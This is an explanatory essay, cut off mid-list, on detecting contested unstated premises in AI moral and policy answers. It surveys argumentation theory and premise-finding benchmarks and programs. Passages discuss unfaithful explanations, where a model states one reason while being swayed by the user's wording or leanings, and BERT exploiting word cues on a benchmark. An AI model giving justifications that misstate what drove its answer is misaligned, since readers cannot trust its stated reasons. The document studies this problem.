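# Finding contested unstated premises in AI-generated moral and policy justifications

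## What is an unstated premise, and why look for one in an AI's argument?

An unstated premise is a claim that an argument depends on but does not state. Philosophers since Aristotle have studied such premises, mostly in speeches, essays and ordinary talk. Their work now also applies to the answers of AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which tell many people what they or their governments ought to do, and why. The reasons given are rarely enough to establish the conclusion. The missing premise is often a value judgment, and sometimes one that many people would reject if they saw it written down.

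The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, support another part, the conclusion. In a deductively valid argument, the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. In most everyday arguments, the premises only make the conclusion more likely or more reasonable to accept.

Take a constructed example. Someone asks an AI assistant what a city should do about its traffic, and the assistant answers: "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre, because the charge would cut average commuting time." The word "because" introduces the premise, and the conclusion comes before it. Now suppose the premise is true. A resident can accept the forecast to the minute and still oppose the charge without contradicting herself, perhaps because she thinks public roads should be free to use. So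 the stated reason does not get the assistant to its conclusion alone. A rough repair looks like this:

- Stated premise: The charge would cut average commuting time.
- Unstated premise: The city should do whatever cuts average commuting time.
- Conclusion: The city should charge drivers to enter the centre.

With the second line in place, the resident can no longer grant both premises and refuse the conclusion. She has to reject one of them, and she knows which. (Other sentences would also close the gap, some of them a good deal more cautious than this one.)

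In logic, an enthymeme is an argument that leaves one or more premises, or its conclusion, unstated. Reconstruction means writing out the argument with the unstated parts supplied. The missing part is usually a premise, but the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton also counts arguments that lack a conclusion, and *The Problem of Missing Premises* describes writers who strongly imply that a thing is wrong without saying so. An assistant does much the same when it lists four drawbacks of the road charge without stating a conclusion.

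### Why people leave premises out

People leave premises unstated when they argue. "Take a coat, because it is freezing" omits the premise that the listener would rather not be cold, and stating it would be tedious and slightly insulting. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, trace this habit to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should not give more information than the exchange requires. Speakers skip what listeners already accept, listeners fill it in with little or no effort, and the conversation moves faster. An argument with an unstated premise is called an enthymeme, and the omission does not in itself make the argument worse.

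The audience may not already accept an unstated premise. The conference paper *Enthymemes* (2006) quotes an encyclopedia definition that describes the missing propositions as those "thought too obvious or apparent to require explicit statement". But the speaker decides what to omit, and the speaker can be wrong about the audience or can prefer not to draw attention to a weak point. The text alone doesn't show whether an omitted premise is one that everyone shares or one that half the readers would dispute.

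Pastor and Oostdijk built their resource from 1,482 tweets about covid and immigration. In one of their examples, the writer tells a politician that they should go to jail for mandating a "useless" vaccine and so taking away the writer's rights. The tweet leaves out the premise that connects the accusation to the verdict, which is that imposing such a mandate is morally wrong. That premise was a large part of what the two sides of the vaccine dispute disagreed about. Pastor and Oostdijk argue that doubtful claims can enter a discussion unnoticed because readers process implicit content so easily, though how often readers really take them in is a question for experiments.

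The road-charge sentence is politer than the tweet, but its unstated premise is no safer. An average commute can get shorter even if some people's commutes get much longer. Suppose that nine commuters each save ten minutes a day, and that a tenth, who gives up her car for two buses, loses forty. The average falls by five minutes. Whether the city is better off depends on whether gains to nine people can make up for a loss to one, and people disagree about that for reasons unrelated to traffic forecasts. The assistant's sentence does nothing to draw the reader's attention to this question.

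### From facts to an "ought"

Moral and policy arguments have gaps of this kind almost by their nature. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. The usual modern version, called the is-ought gap, is that no set of purely factual premises entails a conclusion about what anyone should do. The conclusion of the road-charge argument contains a "should", but its stated premise is a prediction, so the argument also needs an unstated premise about what is worth having or what a city owes its residents.

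In the textbook chapter *Arguments with missing premises*, Shaw works through a harder case, an argument that the state should discourage gay couples from raising children because such children often have psychological problems. The only stated premise is factual. To make the argument close to valid, Shaw has to add the value premise that the state should always do what it can to decrease harm to children. Two factual premises are also missing: that these problems are more common than among the children of heterosexual couples, and that they come from the parents' being gay and not from injustice, such as the bullying those children face. The argument is much easier to attack once these premises are stated. Shaw objects to the value premise too, since the state should not reduce harm to children by violating rights it has to protect or by causing larger harms elsewhere.

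An unstated premise can be about facts as well as values. In arguing for the road charge, the assistant also assumes that no cheaper measure would achieve the same result, which is an empirical question for transport economists.

Hume's point concerns only deduction, and even there logicians have found odd exceptions. For example, "the city has a river" entails that the city either has a river or ought to charge drivers, though nobody could base advice on that conclusion. John Searle argued in 1964 that the bare fact of a promise entails that the promiser ought to keep it, but critics replied that the derivation relies on the premise that people ought to keep their promises. Many words also mix fact and value. If the assistant had written that the charge would save commuters "wasted" hours, it would already have stated part of its value premise.

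Philosophers also disagree about whether everyday arguments should have to meet the deductive standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports growing support for the view that most of them do not follow it, though some philosophers still treat validity as the main test of a good argument. On the looser view, one could say that shorter commutes count in favour of the charge and that no premise is missing. But someone still has to judge that commuting time matters enough to outweigh what drivers lose, and the resident who wants free roads disputes that judgment whether logicians call it a premise or part of the inference.

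A program that flags every "should" resting on facts alone would therefore flag nearly every moral or policy answer an AI gives, including the advice about the coat. An unstated premise is by itself very weak evidence that anything is wrong.

### Who reads these arguments

People already bring such questions to AI systems in large numbers. According to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), roughly 6% of a random sample of one million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, were requests for guidance on what the user should do. Ethics was one of the nine categories Anthropic sorted them into. Most of the requests concerned health, work, relationships or money, but a question in one of those categories, such as whether to leave a partner, can also have a moral side. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes some users who repeatedly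 asked "am I doing the right thing" and adopted the assistant's moral language as their own standard.

On the policy side, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March poll of 1,000 US adults, found that about 23% use chatbots to learn more about a current issue, while 56% never use them for information about politics. People who never ask a chatbot about politics may still read political text that one wrote. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written passages and ran it on written statements from the UK Parliament. It flagged at least one paragraph in 15.5% of the statements from the first four months of 2026. The figure for 2021, before ChatGPT existed, was 2.4%, which roughly indicates the false-alarm rate. A keyword search of these statements, and of motions from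 the Swedish parliament, found no disclosures of AI use.

AI advisers also give reasons more often than human advisers. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT and some with another participant. The odds that an adviser explained a recommendation were about ten times as high for the AI, and participants found its advice more convincing. However, their donations did not differ significantly from those of people who had talked to a human or to nobody. The experiment is good evidence that AI systems give people reasons, but it does not show that those reasons changed how much people donated.

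### Three texts from one model

A model can produce three texts about a single verdict, and a premise missing from one may be present in another. The chain of thought is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. For the road charge, the model might compare bus lanes with parking fees, note that poorer drivers would pay a larger share of their income, and set this aside because the total time saved is large. The justification inside the answer is, in the constructed example, the part that begins with "because". A post-hoc explanation is a justification the model writes after giving its answer. For example, if the user asks why it favoured the charge, the model might reply that it gave most weight to commuters as a whole.

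In this invented case, the value judgment appears in the chain of thought and the post-hoc explanation but not in the answer. Many readers see only the answer, because some products hide or summarize the chain of thought and few users ask a follow-up question about every recommendation.

The longer texts may not record what went on inside the model, though. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the answer, and it can be low, so two kinds of premise need separate names. A needed premise is one that the stated reasons need in order to support the conclusion, and anyone can look for it using the text alone. A used premise is a consideration that influenced the verdict, stated or not, and finding it takes evidence about the model. For example, an assistant might recommend the road charge because the user's wording suggested a dislike of cars, but give commuting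 time as its reason. The argument would still need the same premise as before.

Something like this may have happened in the donation experiment. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 runs. When it advised participants in conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70. The researchers conclude that the model accommodated the user's perspective. If so, the user's leanings helped produce the advice, whatever reasons the model gave for it.

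### How studies keep score

Studies of unstated premises usually report how much human labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. If two people sort 100 arguments into those with a gap and those without, and each finds a gap in half of them, chance alone would produce about 50 agreements. If they agree on 80, kappa is (80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale and also works with more than two labellers and with missing labels. F1 measures how well a program finds premises, from 0 to 1. If the program proposes 50 premises, 40 of them correct, and the full list has 80, then 0.8 of its proposals are correct and it has found 0.5 of the list, so F1 is 0.62.

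For comparison, Maier and colleagues discarded every item in their coding scheme with a kappa below 0.60. Pastor and Oostdijk's labellers reached an alpha of 0.516 when deciding whether a tweet contained an enthymeme at all. Suvanto and colleagues' parliamentary classifier had an F1 of 0.940 on English text, but its task was easier to score because they knew which test passages a machine had written, and no such record exists for a missing premise.

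### Four tasks

Finding a contested unstated premise involves four tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. The first is to detect a gap in the argument. For the road charge, this means noticing that someone could believe the forecast and still reject the charge. The second is to write out the missing premise as a sentence that a person can accept or reject. This is harder because several sentences could fill the gap, and they commit the assistant to different things.

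The third task is to judge whether the premise is contested, meaning that a substantial share of the people concerned would reject it if asked. This depends on what drivers, bus passengers and shopkeepers in the city think, which logic can't settle, and a premise can be contested in one city and widely accepted in another. The last task is to show the premise to the reader in a form that helps with the decision. If a program printed forty assumptions under every answer, few people would read far enough to find the one about who loses time and who gains it, even if it was there.

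## Which premise is missing when several would fill the gap?

The road-charge argument becomes valid if we add the premise that the city should do whatever cuts average commuting time. But infinitely many other premises would also make it valid. They commit the assistant to very different things, and a reader who rejects one may accept another. So who disagrees with the argument, and why, depends on which premise we add, and we can't choose it by validity alone.

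The simplest way to make any argument valid is to add the premise that if the stated premises are true, so is the conclusion. The philosopher Trudy Govier, who wrote *The Problem of Missing Premises*, calls this the associated conditional, though "bare conditional" is easier to remember. For the road charge, the premise is that if the charge would cut average commuting time, the city should charge drivers to enter the centre. Adding it doesn't help justify the recommendation, because anyone who doubted that the forecast supports the recommendation will doubt the new premise for the same reasons. Govier would therefore never count the bare conditional as a missing premise.

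If we always add a premise to permit the step from premises to conclusion, we never reach the conclusion, as Lewis Carroll showed in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts the premises, and accepts that if they are true the conclusion is true, but will not draw the conclusion until Achilles writes down one more premise that permits the step. Achilles writes it down, and the tortoise asks for another. At some point a reasoner has to follow a rule without also listing it as a premise.

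The bare conditional, "if P, then c", is the weakest premise that closes the gap between the stated premises P and the conclusion c. This is because P and an added premise S together entail c exactly when S entails the conditional. There is no limit to how much stronger than the conditional S can be.

### Four ways to close the gap

Here are four candidates for the road charge:

- Bare conditional: If the charge would cut average commuting time, the city should charge drivers to enter the centre.
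- Sweeping premise: The city should do whatever cuts average commuting time.
- Average-benefit premise: The city should adopt a transport measure if residents gain more from it on average than they lose.
- Fairness premise: The city should adopt a transport measure if residents gain more from it on average than they lose and nobody ends up much worse off without compensation.

The two longer premises support the conclusion only with further factual assumptions, and the more cautious value judgment needs more of them. With the average-benefit premise, the argument must also assume that the time saved is worth more to residents than the money they pay and the trouble the charge causes them. With the fairness premise, it must assume this and also that no one loses heavily, or that the city compensates those who do.

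Almost everyone would reject the sweeping premise, because it would also justify a rule that nobody who lives more than five kilometres away may work in the centre. That rule would cut average commuting time too. The average-benefit premise has supporters, including many economists who judge policies by adding up costs and benefits, but the commuter who gives up her car for two buses has an obvious reason to reject it. She could accept the fairness premise, but then the argument fails on its facts, because she is much worse off and the assistant has offered her nothing.

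The resident who thinks public roads should be free to use would also reject the fairness premise, because she isn't asking for compensation. Someone who objects to cameras that record every car might reject it too. Everyone who believes the forecast but opposes the charge has to reject the bare conditional, so rejecting it shows that they disagree with the assistant but not what they disagree about.

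The resident who wants free roads rejects all four candidate premises. An objection like hers, which applies to every plausible candidate, counts against the assistant's argument, while an objection to the sweeping premise alone may only show that whoever reconstructed the argument supplied the wrong premise.

### Needed premises and used premises

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher Robert Ennis, who distinguished several kinds of implicit assumption in 1982. David Hitchcock, in *The Problem of Missing Premisses*, lists three. Backups support a stated premise, as a traffic model might support the commuting forecast. Presuppositions are claims without which a premise would make no sense, for example that the city has a centre people drive into. Gap-fillers connect the premises to the conclusion, and only they count as missing premises here. Govier insists on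 this limit because every argument also assumes that its words have meanings and that its names refer to something, and an analyst could never finish listing such assumptions.

Ennis also distinguished needed premises, which the argument requires, from used premises, which the arguer relied on. According to Burke's *Unstated Premises* (1985), Ennis treated a claim about a used premise as a hypothesis about which unstated reason best explains why the person argued as she did, given what we know about her and the occasion.

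Ennis told the analyst to be generous with needed premises and pick the most plausible candidate. Burke objected that a claim can't be more plausible than something it entails, at least once people notice the entailment. A reader who is 60% confident in the average-benefit premise and the facts that go with it has to be at least 60% confident in the bare conditional. Ennis's advice therefore never gives the analyst a reason to prefer another candidate to the bare conditional, which is useless.

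Other rules are not much better. The philosopher Thomas Schwartz recommended choosing the most general premise that is still plausible, because a general claim is likely to be the reason behind a narrower one, and so is more likely to be the ultimate reason for the conclusion. Burke argues that if a critic then finds a counterexample to the general premise that doesn't apply to a narrower one, the critic must switch to the narrower premise, because it is now more plausible. Govier sees a trade-off, because a general premise goes beyond the original argument, which makes it useful to a critic but also means the author may never have held it.

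"The needed premise" is shorthand, because strictly the argument needs only the bare conditional that if the stated premises are true, so is the conclusion. An analyst who names a more informative premise is judging what could reasonably support that conditional, and someone else can reject that judgment without making a logical error.

Used premises are difficult in a different way, because they may not exist as sentences anywhere. In *What is an Assumption?*, Delin, Chittleborough and Delin (1994) consider a person boiling an egg, who assumes that it will not explode and that it will not turn into a wombat, but surely doesn't store a list of such propositions. They suggest that an assumption is a limit on what someone considers. In an informal experiment from 1967, one of them gave two groups of 15 students a puzzle that most people get wrong at first because they assume, without noticing,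 that their lines must stay inside a square of dots. After a minute, he told one group that a false assumption was holding them up. The two groups took almost exactly the same time on average. The experiment was small, and a dot puzzle is very different from a policy argument, but the result suggests that people can't simply look up their own assumptions. Likewise, an assistant that recommends the road charge may have relied on no principle about winners and losers, and may just have generated nothing about who loses.

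### Help from context and from common patterns

The argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst start with the bare conditional, which they call the logical minimum. The analyst then looks for the pragmatic optimum, the most informative premise that makes the argument valid and that the context allows the analyst to attribute to the speaker. In one of their examples, "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave," the logical minimum is that if he is an Englishman, he is brave. The pragmatic optimum is that all English people are brave, which a listener can at least argue about.

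How well this works depends on how much context there is. The road-charge sentence alone gives an analyst almost no basis for choosing a premise. If the assistant had earlier proposed a rebate for low-paid drivers, the fairness premise would be a good candidate for the optimum. If it had instead ranked five measures by the minutes they save, a premise closer to the sweeping one would fit better.

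Walton's approach was to catalogue common patterns of argument, or argumentation schemes, each with a standard set of premises. The pattern behind most policy advice is practical reasoning, which runs from a goal and a means to an action. The simplest version that Walton, in *Goal-Based Reasoning for Argumentation*, describes comes to this:

- Goal premise: The agent has a goal, G.
- Means premise: Action A is a way for the agent to achieve G.
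- Conclusion: The agent ought, practically speaking, to do A.

In the road-charge argument, the agent is the city and A is the charge. The stated reason supplies the means premise, so the missing part is the goal of shorter average commutes. Identifying the missing part this way is more useful than testing for validity, because the analyst then knows what kind of sentence to look for.

The scheme is not deductively valid, and it shouldn't be. Macagno and Walton (2018), in *Practical Reasoning Arguments*, repeat the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a bad argument that fits it: blowing up a house is a way of killing a fly, so someone who wants to kill the fly should blow up the house. To catch such cases, each scheme comes with critical questions. For practical reasoning, Macagno and Walton ask whether there are other means to the goal, whether this one is acceptable or the best, whether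 the agent can carry it out, whether it has bad side effects, and whether the agent has conflicting goals. The question about side effects leads to the commuter on two buses. The question about conflicting goals leads to the resident who wants free roads, provided that the city shares her goal to some extent.

The computer scientists Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon proposed a longer scheme that also includes the value the goal promotes and comes with sixteen critical questions. Macagno and Walton welcome the attention to values but object that the scheme lists premises without any conditional linking them to the conclusion. They also warn that people who rank their values in the same order can still disagree about how to describe the situation. For example, one resident may see the road charge as a fee for scarce space while another sees it as a tax on going to work.

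Argument schemes identify the type of premise that is missing but often not its strength. The premise "The city has the goal of shorter average commutes" doesn't specify how much anyone should have to give up for that goal. When an answer doesn't mention side effects, the scheme can't show whether the assistant assumed there were none or thought they were unimportant. Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, describes the schemes as enthymematic, meaning that they leave premises unstated, so an argument that fits a scheme perfectly may still have a gap.

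### Is anything missing at all?

Hitchcock worked on rules for finding the missing premise and later concluded that in general no premise is missing. His earlier method was to generalise over the terms an argument repeats. One example is the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. Generalising over every repeated term gives the premise that anything no more dangerous than some other thing should have the same status. A critic can reply that driving should require a licence even if it were no more dangerous than cycling, which requires none. Hitchcock thought this unfair to the argument and restricted the premise to recreational drugs. The restriction is sensible, but it came from his sense of what was fair and plausible in the context.

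Hitchcock argues against looking for a missing premise at all. When people reason privately with an argument that has such a gap, they are not aware of leaving anything out. Nor can they be omitting a premise because the audience already knows it, since they are the audience. In samples that Hitchcock examined, the conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in only 6% of arguments in scholarly books and 7.7% of those from callers to radio shows. Because more than nine in ten of these arguments fail the logician's standard of completeness, it may well be the wrong standard.

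Hitchcock would instead ask whether an acceptable general rule covers the step from premises to conclusion, including in cases that have never come up. The rule permits the inference and is not a further premise. For the road charge, a rule that the city should do anything that cuts average commuting time fails because it would also justify the ban on distant workers, while a rule about average benefit might survive. But the disputed value judgment would then be in the rule, where a reader can object to it as easily as to a premise. Another problem is that the introspective evidence comes from people. Hitchcock invites readers to check what they notice while they reason, and nobody can check a language model that way.

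Don Levi raises a more radical objection in *The Case of the Missing Premise*. He blames the problem on the practice of rewriting what people say as a list of premises with a conclusion. In one of his cases, a nurse who had assisted at 5,000 births wrote to the advice column Dear Abby to object to letting a three-year-old watch his mother give birth. Her reason was that husbands in the delivery room were always a nuisance and she lived in fear that they would faint. An analyst would probably supply the premise that relatives do badly at births. Levi infers that the nurse had worked in hospitals that did little to make relatives welcome, and that she had not considered births elsewhere. The general premise is therefore broader than what she said, and a premise restricted to such hospitals attributes to her a distinction she never drew. Levi would rather imagine how she would answer the mother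 and let the argument emerge from that exchange.

Levi also thinks Govier misread one of her own examples. The biologist Garrett Hardin wrote that sterilising a woman after her twentieth child would not shock his readers, so they should let the number fall until it was low enough to control population. Govier treats this as an outright fallacy. Levi went back to the 1970 editorial. Hardin's proposal of forced sterilisation is just as ugly there, but he argues for it on other grounds, and Levi reads the thought experiment as an attempt to weaken the resistance Hardin expected.

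Levi thinks invented examples are even worse, because nobody is saying anything in them. That criticism applies to the road-charge sentence. Real AI answers have a context, which includes the user's question, earlier messages and often instructions from the company that runs the product. An analyst who cuts out one sentence and lists its premises ignores that context. Levi accepts that a premise-and-conclusion paraphrase can help, as long as nobody mistakes it for the whole argument. But he offers no method to replace it and doubts that one is necessary, so he gives little help to analysts who have thousands of answers to check.

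### Starting from what the author believes

Brun and Rott (2013), in *Interpreting Enthymematic Arguments Using Belief Revision*, keep the logic and give up the hunt for a particular premise. People always argue against a background of beliefs, most of which they don't mention. So the interpreter first ascribes a belief state, B, to the author. B includes the sentences the author accepts, with everything that follows from them, and also reflects which of them the author would give up first. The interpreter then asks whether B together with the premises P supports the conclusion c:

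B + P ⊢ c

This test is too easy to pass. An assistant that recommends the road charge presumably accepts its own recommendation, so B already contains c and will support it whatever P is. The interpreter therefore has to pretend that the author doesn't accept c yet. That means removing c from B, along with enough other beliefs that c no longer follows from the rest, and then adding P to see whether c comes back:

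(B ÷ c) ∗ P ⊢ c

The sign ÷ means removal, and ∗ means adding P while giving up whatever conflicts with it, which matters when authors argue from premises they don't believe.

Suppose B contains the commuting forecast (P), the recommendation (c), and the average-benefit premise with its supporting facts (V). P and V together entail c, so the interpreter can't remove c without also removing P or V. If the author holds P less firmly than V, the interpreter removes P. Adding P back restores c, and the argument passes. If the author holds V less firmly, the interpreter removes V and keeps P. Adding P then changes nothing, so c stays out and the argument fails.

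Brun and Rott accept the odd consequence that the premises an author states must be the ones she would give up most easily. This might suit an adviser who states a traffic forecast and leaves unstated her firmer belief that average benefit is what counts. Her readers could easily be surer of the forecast than of that belief. Brun and Rott note that authors sometimes argue from what they think the audience believes, but leave that case for later research.

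When an argument fails the test, either the author reasoned badly or the interpreter was wrong about B. A strict interpreter declares the argument invalid, while a more charitable one changes B just enough that adding P would support c, then judges whether the new B is similar enough to the old one to be believable. The change is small and reasonable for "Socrates was a hoplite; therefore he was a soldier". But for "Every Catholic priest is male, so John is a Catholic priest", it would be kinder to say the author made a mistake than to ascribe the strange belief that would make the argument work. Brun and Rott have no formula for "similar enough", and they expect skilled interpreters to disagree.

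Interpreters also start from different versions of B. Brun and Rott have them begin with the beliefs they would hold in the author's place, then correct these using what they know about the author. An economist who already accepts the average-benefit premise may include it in B without noticing, and the road-charge argument then passes at once. The resident who favors free roads won't include it, so she has to decide whether to revise B or reject the argument. So the method is least likely to reveal a contested premise to people who already hold it.

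The test has other limits as a way of finding premises. Brun and Rott deny that there is any fact about which premises are "missing", so a successful test doesn't identify one premise as the missing one. They also consider only arguments that the author means to be deductively valid, whereas many policy answers claim only that a reason counts in favour of something.

### What could B be for a language model?

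Brun and Rott wrote about human authors. For a language model, researchers could look for B in the internal states that produced the recommendation. If they could read those states reliably, they would learn by experiment which premises the model used. They might not find anything like a sentence there, for the reasons Delin and colleagues give for people.

A researcher could also ask the model whether it accepts the average-benefit premise, using many different wordings, and include the premise in B if the model usually agrees. But B has to be consistent, and the model's answers may conflict. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, the model was far more generous when the researchers asked it directly than when it advised participants. To fit both results into one B, an interpreter would have to add something like a principle of deferring to the user. Another possibility is that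 the background to the advice included some of the participants' own beliefs.

The most practical option is to use commitments instead of beliefs. Walton defines a commitment as a proposition that an agent has gone on record as accepting, and he counts software among the agents that can reason from goals. Macagno and Walton point out that a speaker can be committed to something without believing it, and that other people can establish the commitment from the text. For an AI assistant, B would then be what it has said or taken for granted so far in the conversation, which anyone with the transcript could check.

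But this B is often nearly empty. After the single sentence about the road charge, the record contains a forecast and a recommendation, with nothing to connect them. A charitable interpreter can supply the connection, but the smallest addition that does so is the bare conditional again, that if the charge would cut average commuting time, the city should introduce it. Anything more informative has to come from the rest of the conversation or from the interpreter.

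### Too little charity and too much

An interpreter with too little charity produces a straw man. A critic who ascribes the sweeping premise to the assistant can refute it in a sentence without addressing anything the assistant relied on. Shaw's reconstruction of the argument about gay parents runs a similar risk. A defender could avoid Shaw's objection about rights by dropping the word "always" from the premise about decreasing harm to children, although the factual premises would still need a defence. Burke's reply to Schwartz suggests checking whether a narrower premise would fill the gap and survive the objection before announcing a refutation.

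An interpreter who is too charitable repairs the argument and credits the author with the repair. The fairness premise makes the assistant look considerate, but the assistant's sentence doesn't mention people who lose from the charge. A reader who sees only the repaired version may believe that the assistant weighed their losses. Govier compares such reconstructions to a beautiful portrait, whose beauty is no evidence that it looks like the sitter. People now call the deliberate version steelmanning, and some critics find it arrogant because the interpreter presumes to know the best form of someone else's position. It can also hide that other people reason in ways the interpreter would find odd or plainly wrong.

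As Govier argues, the right amount of charity depends on the purpose. A council deciding whether to introduce the charge should look for the best argument available, whoever gave it. Someone who wants to know which premises an AI answer depends on has to stay close to the text, and for that purpose too much charity seems a worse mistake than too little. A straw man wrongs a human author, but misreading a language model mainly harms the reader, and a repaired argument hides the premise she might have rejected. Too little charity produces false alarms, and a reader who finds an absurd principle under every answer will soon stop looking.

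An analyst doesn't always have to choose one premise. The average-benefit premise and the fairness premise differ on whether a heavy loss to one commuter can count against the charge, and the assistant's answer leaves that open. The analyst can put that question to the reader or ask the assistant, though the assistant's reply would be a post-hoc explanation and wouldn't prove what it relied on the first time.

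## How do programs find and write out missing premises?

Analysts with thousands of AI answers to check need programs to do part of the work. Early programs only chose between two premises written by people. Later ones write the premises themselves, and those that go furthest rebuild a whole essay as a list of premises and a conclusion. The difficulty, for programs as for human analysts, is finding a reason to choose one of the many sentences that would fill the gap.

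### Choosing between two premises

Earlier researchers asked people to write missing premises freely, but the answers varied so much in depth and content that the work stopped at a preliminary analysis. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) turned the problem into a multiple-choice test. A program receives a reason, a claim and a short description of the debate they come from, and must pick the argument's unstated warrant from two options. "Warrant" is the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's term for what permits the step from the reason to the claim.

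The arguments came from readers' comments on *New York Times* debates. One reader wrote that declawing cats should be illegal because cats need their claws for defence and instinct. To produce the two options, a paid online worker first reversed the claim to say that declawing should be legal, then looked for a premise that would make the same reason support it, which was "most house cats don't face enemies". A worker then changed that premise as little as possible to make it support the original claim, and the result was "most house cats face enemies". Other workers checked the results. The 5,000 initial comments produced only 1,970 test items, partly because many arguments become nonsense when reversed this way.

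The correct warrant doesn't have to be true. One commenter argued that marijuana isn't a gateway drug because milk isn't one, even though most people drink it as children. The correct warrant is "milk is similar to marijuana", a silly premise that the argument needs. A program that picks whichever option sounds more sensible will get this item wrong.

Habernal and colleagues gave 173 people ten questions each. The average score was 79.8%, rising to 90.9% among people with extensive training in reasoning. Knowing the topic made almost no difference. The researchers' best program scored 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

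Two years later, *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) showed that Google's language model BERT could do well on the task without being given the argument. Trained on the full task, BERT reached 77% in the best of 20 runs, which made the task look nearly solved. Niven and Kao didn't believe the result, so they removed the reason and the claim and left only the two warrants. BERT still reached 71%, even though nobody can answer the question without an argument to complete.

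BERT had learned which words tend to appear in correct warrants. The most useful word was "not". In 64% of the items, only one of the two warrants contained it, and choosing that warrant was right 61% of the time. Together, small cues like this could explain BERT's whole score.

Niven and Kao then added a copy of every item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. For example, one argument is that Google is not a harmful monopoly because people can choose not to use it. This needs the premise that other search engines don't redirect to Google. When the claim is changed to say that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the other warrant becomes the correct one. Every pair of warrants now appears twice, with a different correct answer each time, so the wording of the warrants no longer indicates which one is correct. BERT never scored above 53% on this version.

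Current models do much better on the original test. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scores 79.3% with no training on the task, about as well as an untrained person. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the 2018 data and got 91.7%. When they first taught it to reconstruct arguments, it got 92.6%, slightly above the average for people with extensive training. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than either, so they have probably come close to solving the task. But a model trained on the 2018 data can learn the same word cues that BERT did, and Qwen's score doesn't show how much it relied on them. GPT-4o-mini wasn't trained for the task, but the test has been public for years and may have been in its general training data.

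Writing a warrant is harder to score than choosing one. Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) collected 46 argumentation tasks in *ArgBench*, including the 2018 task and four in which the model must write the warrant. They score the written warrants by how close they are in meaning to a reference text, and acknowledge that automatic measures have limitations. Such a score could easily miss the difference between the sweeping premise about the road charge and a more cautious one, since both are about the city, its transport and what it should do.

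### Letting two models argue about it

Ku, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLM Debate Unveils the Premise Left Unsaid*, kept the 2018 task and its input but had two copies of GPT-4o-mini discuss each question. The output was the premise both copies agreed on. If they still disagreed after ten rounds, the answer counted as wrong.

In one version, each copy chose the premise it found more convincing and defended that. In the other, the researchers assigned one premise to each copy, with instructions to defend it at first and to look for agreement later. They tried both versions with the copies taking turns and with both writing at once. On the 444 test questions, the results were:

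| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model, no debate | 79.3% |
| Assigned sides, taking turns | 69.8% |
| Assigned sides, writing at once | 72.1% |
| Chosen sides, taking turns | 86.9% |
| Chosen sides, writing at once | 84.5% |

Assigning sides made the models perform worse than a single model working alone. Each copy of the model was assigned one of two options, so one copy always began by defending the wrong premise. Ku and colleagues found that it did so in emphatic language, with openings such as "It must be true that", and that the other copy sometimes switched to the wrong premise. In one transcript, the copy with the weaker premise persuades the other to abandon the right answer. The scoring may also account for some of the drop, because copies that start on opposite sides are further from agreement, and running out of rounds before agreeing counted as an error.

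With chosen sides, the turn-taking debate corrected 49 of the single model's wrong answers and replaced 15 of its right answers with wrong ones. Ku and colleagues attribute the gain to the exchange of reasons. Raising the limit on rounds made no significant difference, so more text alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. Ku and colleagues did not compare the debate with a majority vote over several answers from one model, which also often improves accuracy.

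Their prompt asks for the assumption that "the speaker must have held for the reason to support the claim", which doesn't distinguish the needed premise from the used premise. The test also fits the idea of a gap only loosely. In one of their examples, the claim is that young people's votes matter, the reason is that all votes matter, and the options are that many young people vote and that many don't. The argument needs neither premise, because if all votes matter, then young people's votes do.

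### Turning sentences into logic

Other programs start with arguments already written in logical notation. They search a stock of formulas for one that makes the claim follow when added to the stated premises, a kind of search logicians call abduction. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) gives an example in which *r* stands for "the weather report predicts rain" and *u* for "take an umbrella". The premise *r* doesn't entail *u*, but *r* together with *r → u* does, so the program adds *r → u*. David and Hunter's 2025 framework extends this approach to maps of connected arguments, in which both premises and claims can be implicit.

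The added formula *r → u* is only the bare conditional. A program of this kind can add a more informative formula, such as one about people not wanting to get wet, only if someone has already put it in the stock. Feng and Hunter call this the main weakness of symbolic methods, which assume a large enough stock of formulas without specifying where it comes from.

Their own solution is to have a language model supply the premises. The pipeline they published in March 2026 works like this:

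1. DeepSeek v3.2, a Chinese language model, receives a premise and a claim and writes one, two or three short statements leading from one to the other. It also writes an unhelpful chain, which leads somewhere else.
2. A parser turns each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, ignoring details such as tense and the difference between singular and plural.
3. Another program turns the graph into a logical formula. "The boy does not want to go" becomes *arg0(want, boy) ∧ ¬(arg1(want, go) ∧ arg0(go, boy))*, where *arg0* marks who acts and *arg1* marks what the action concerns.
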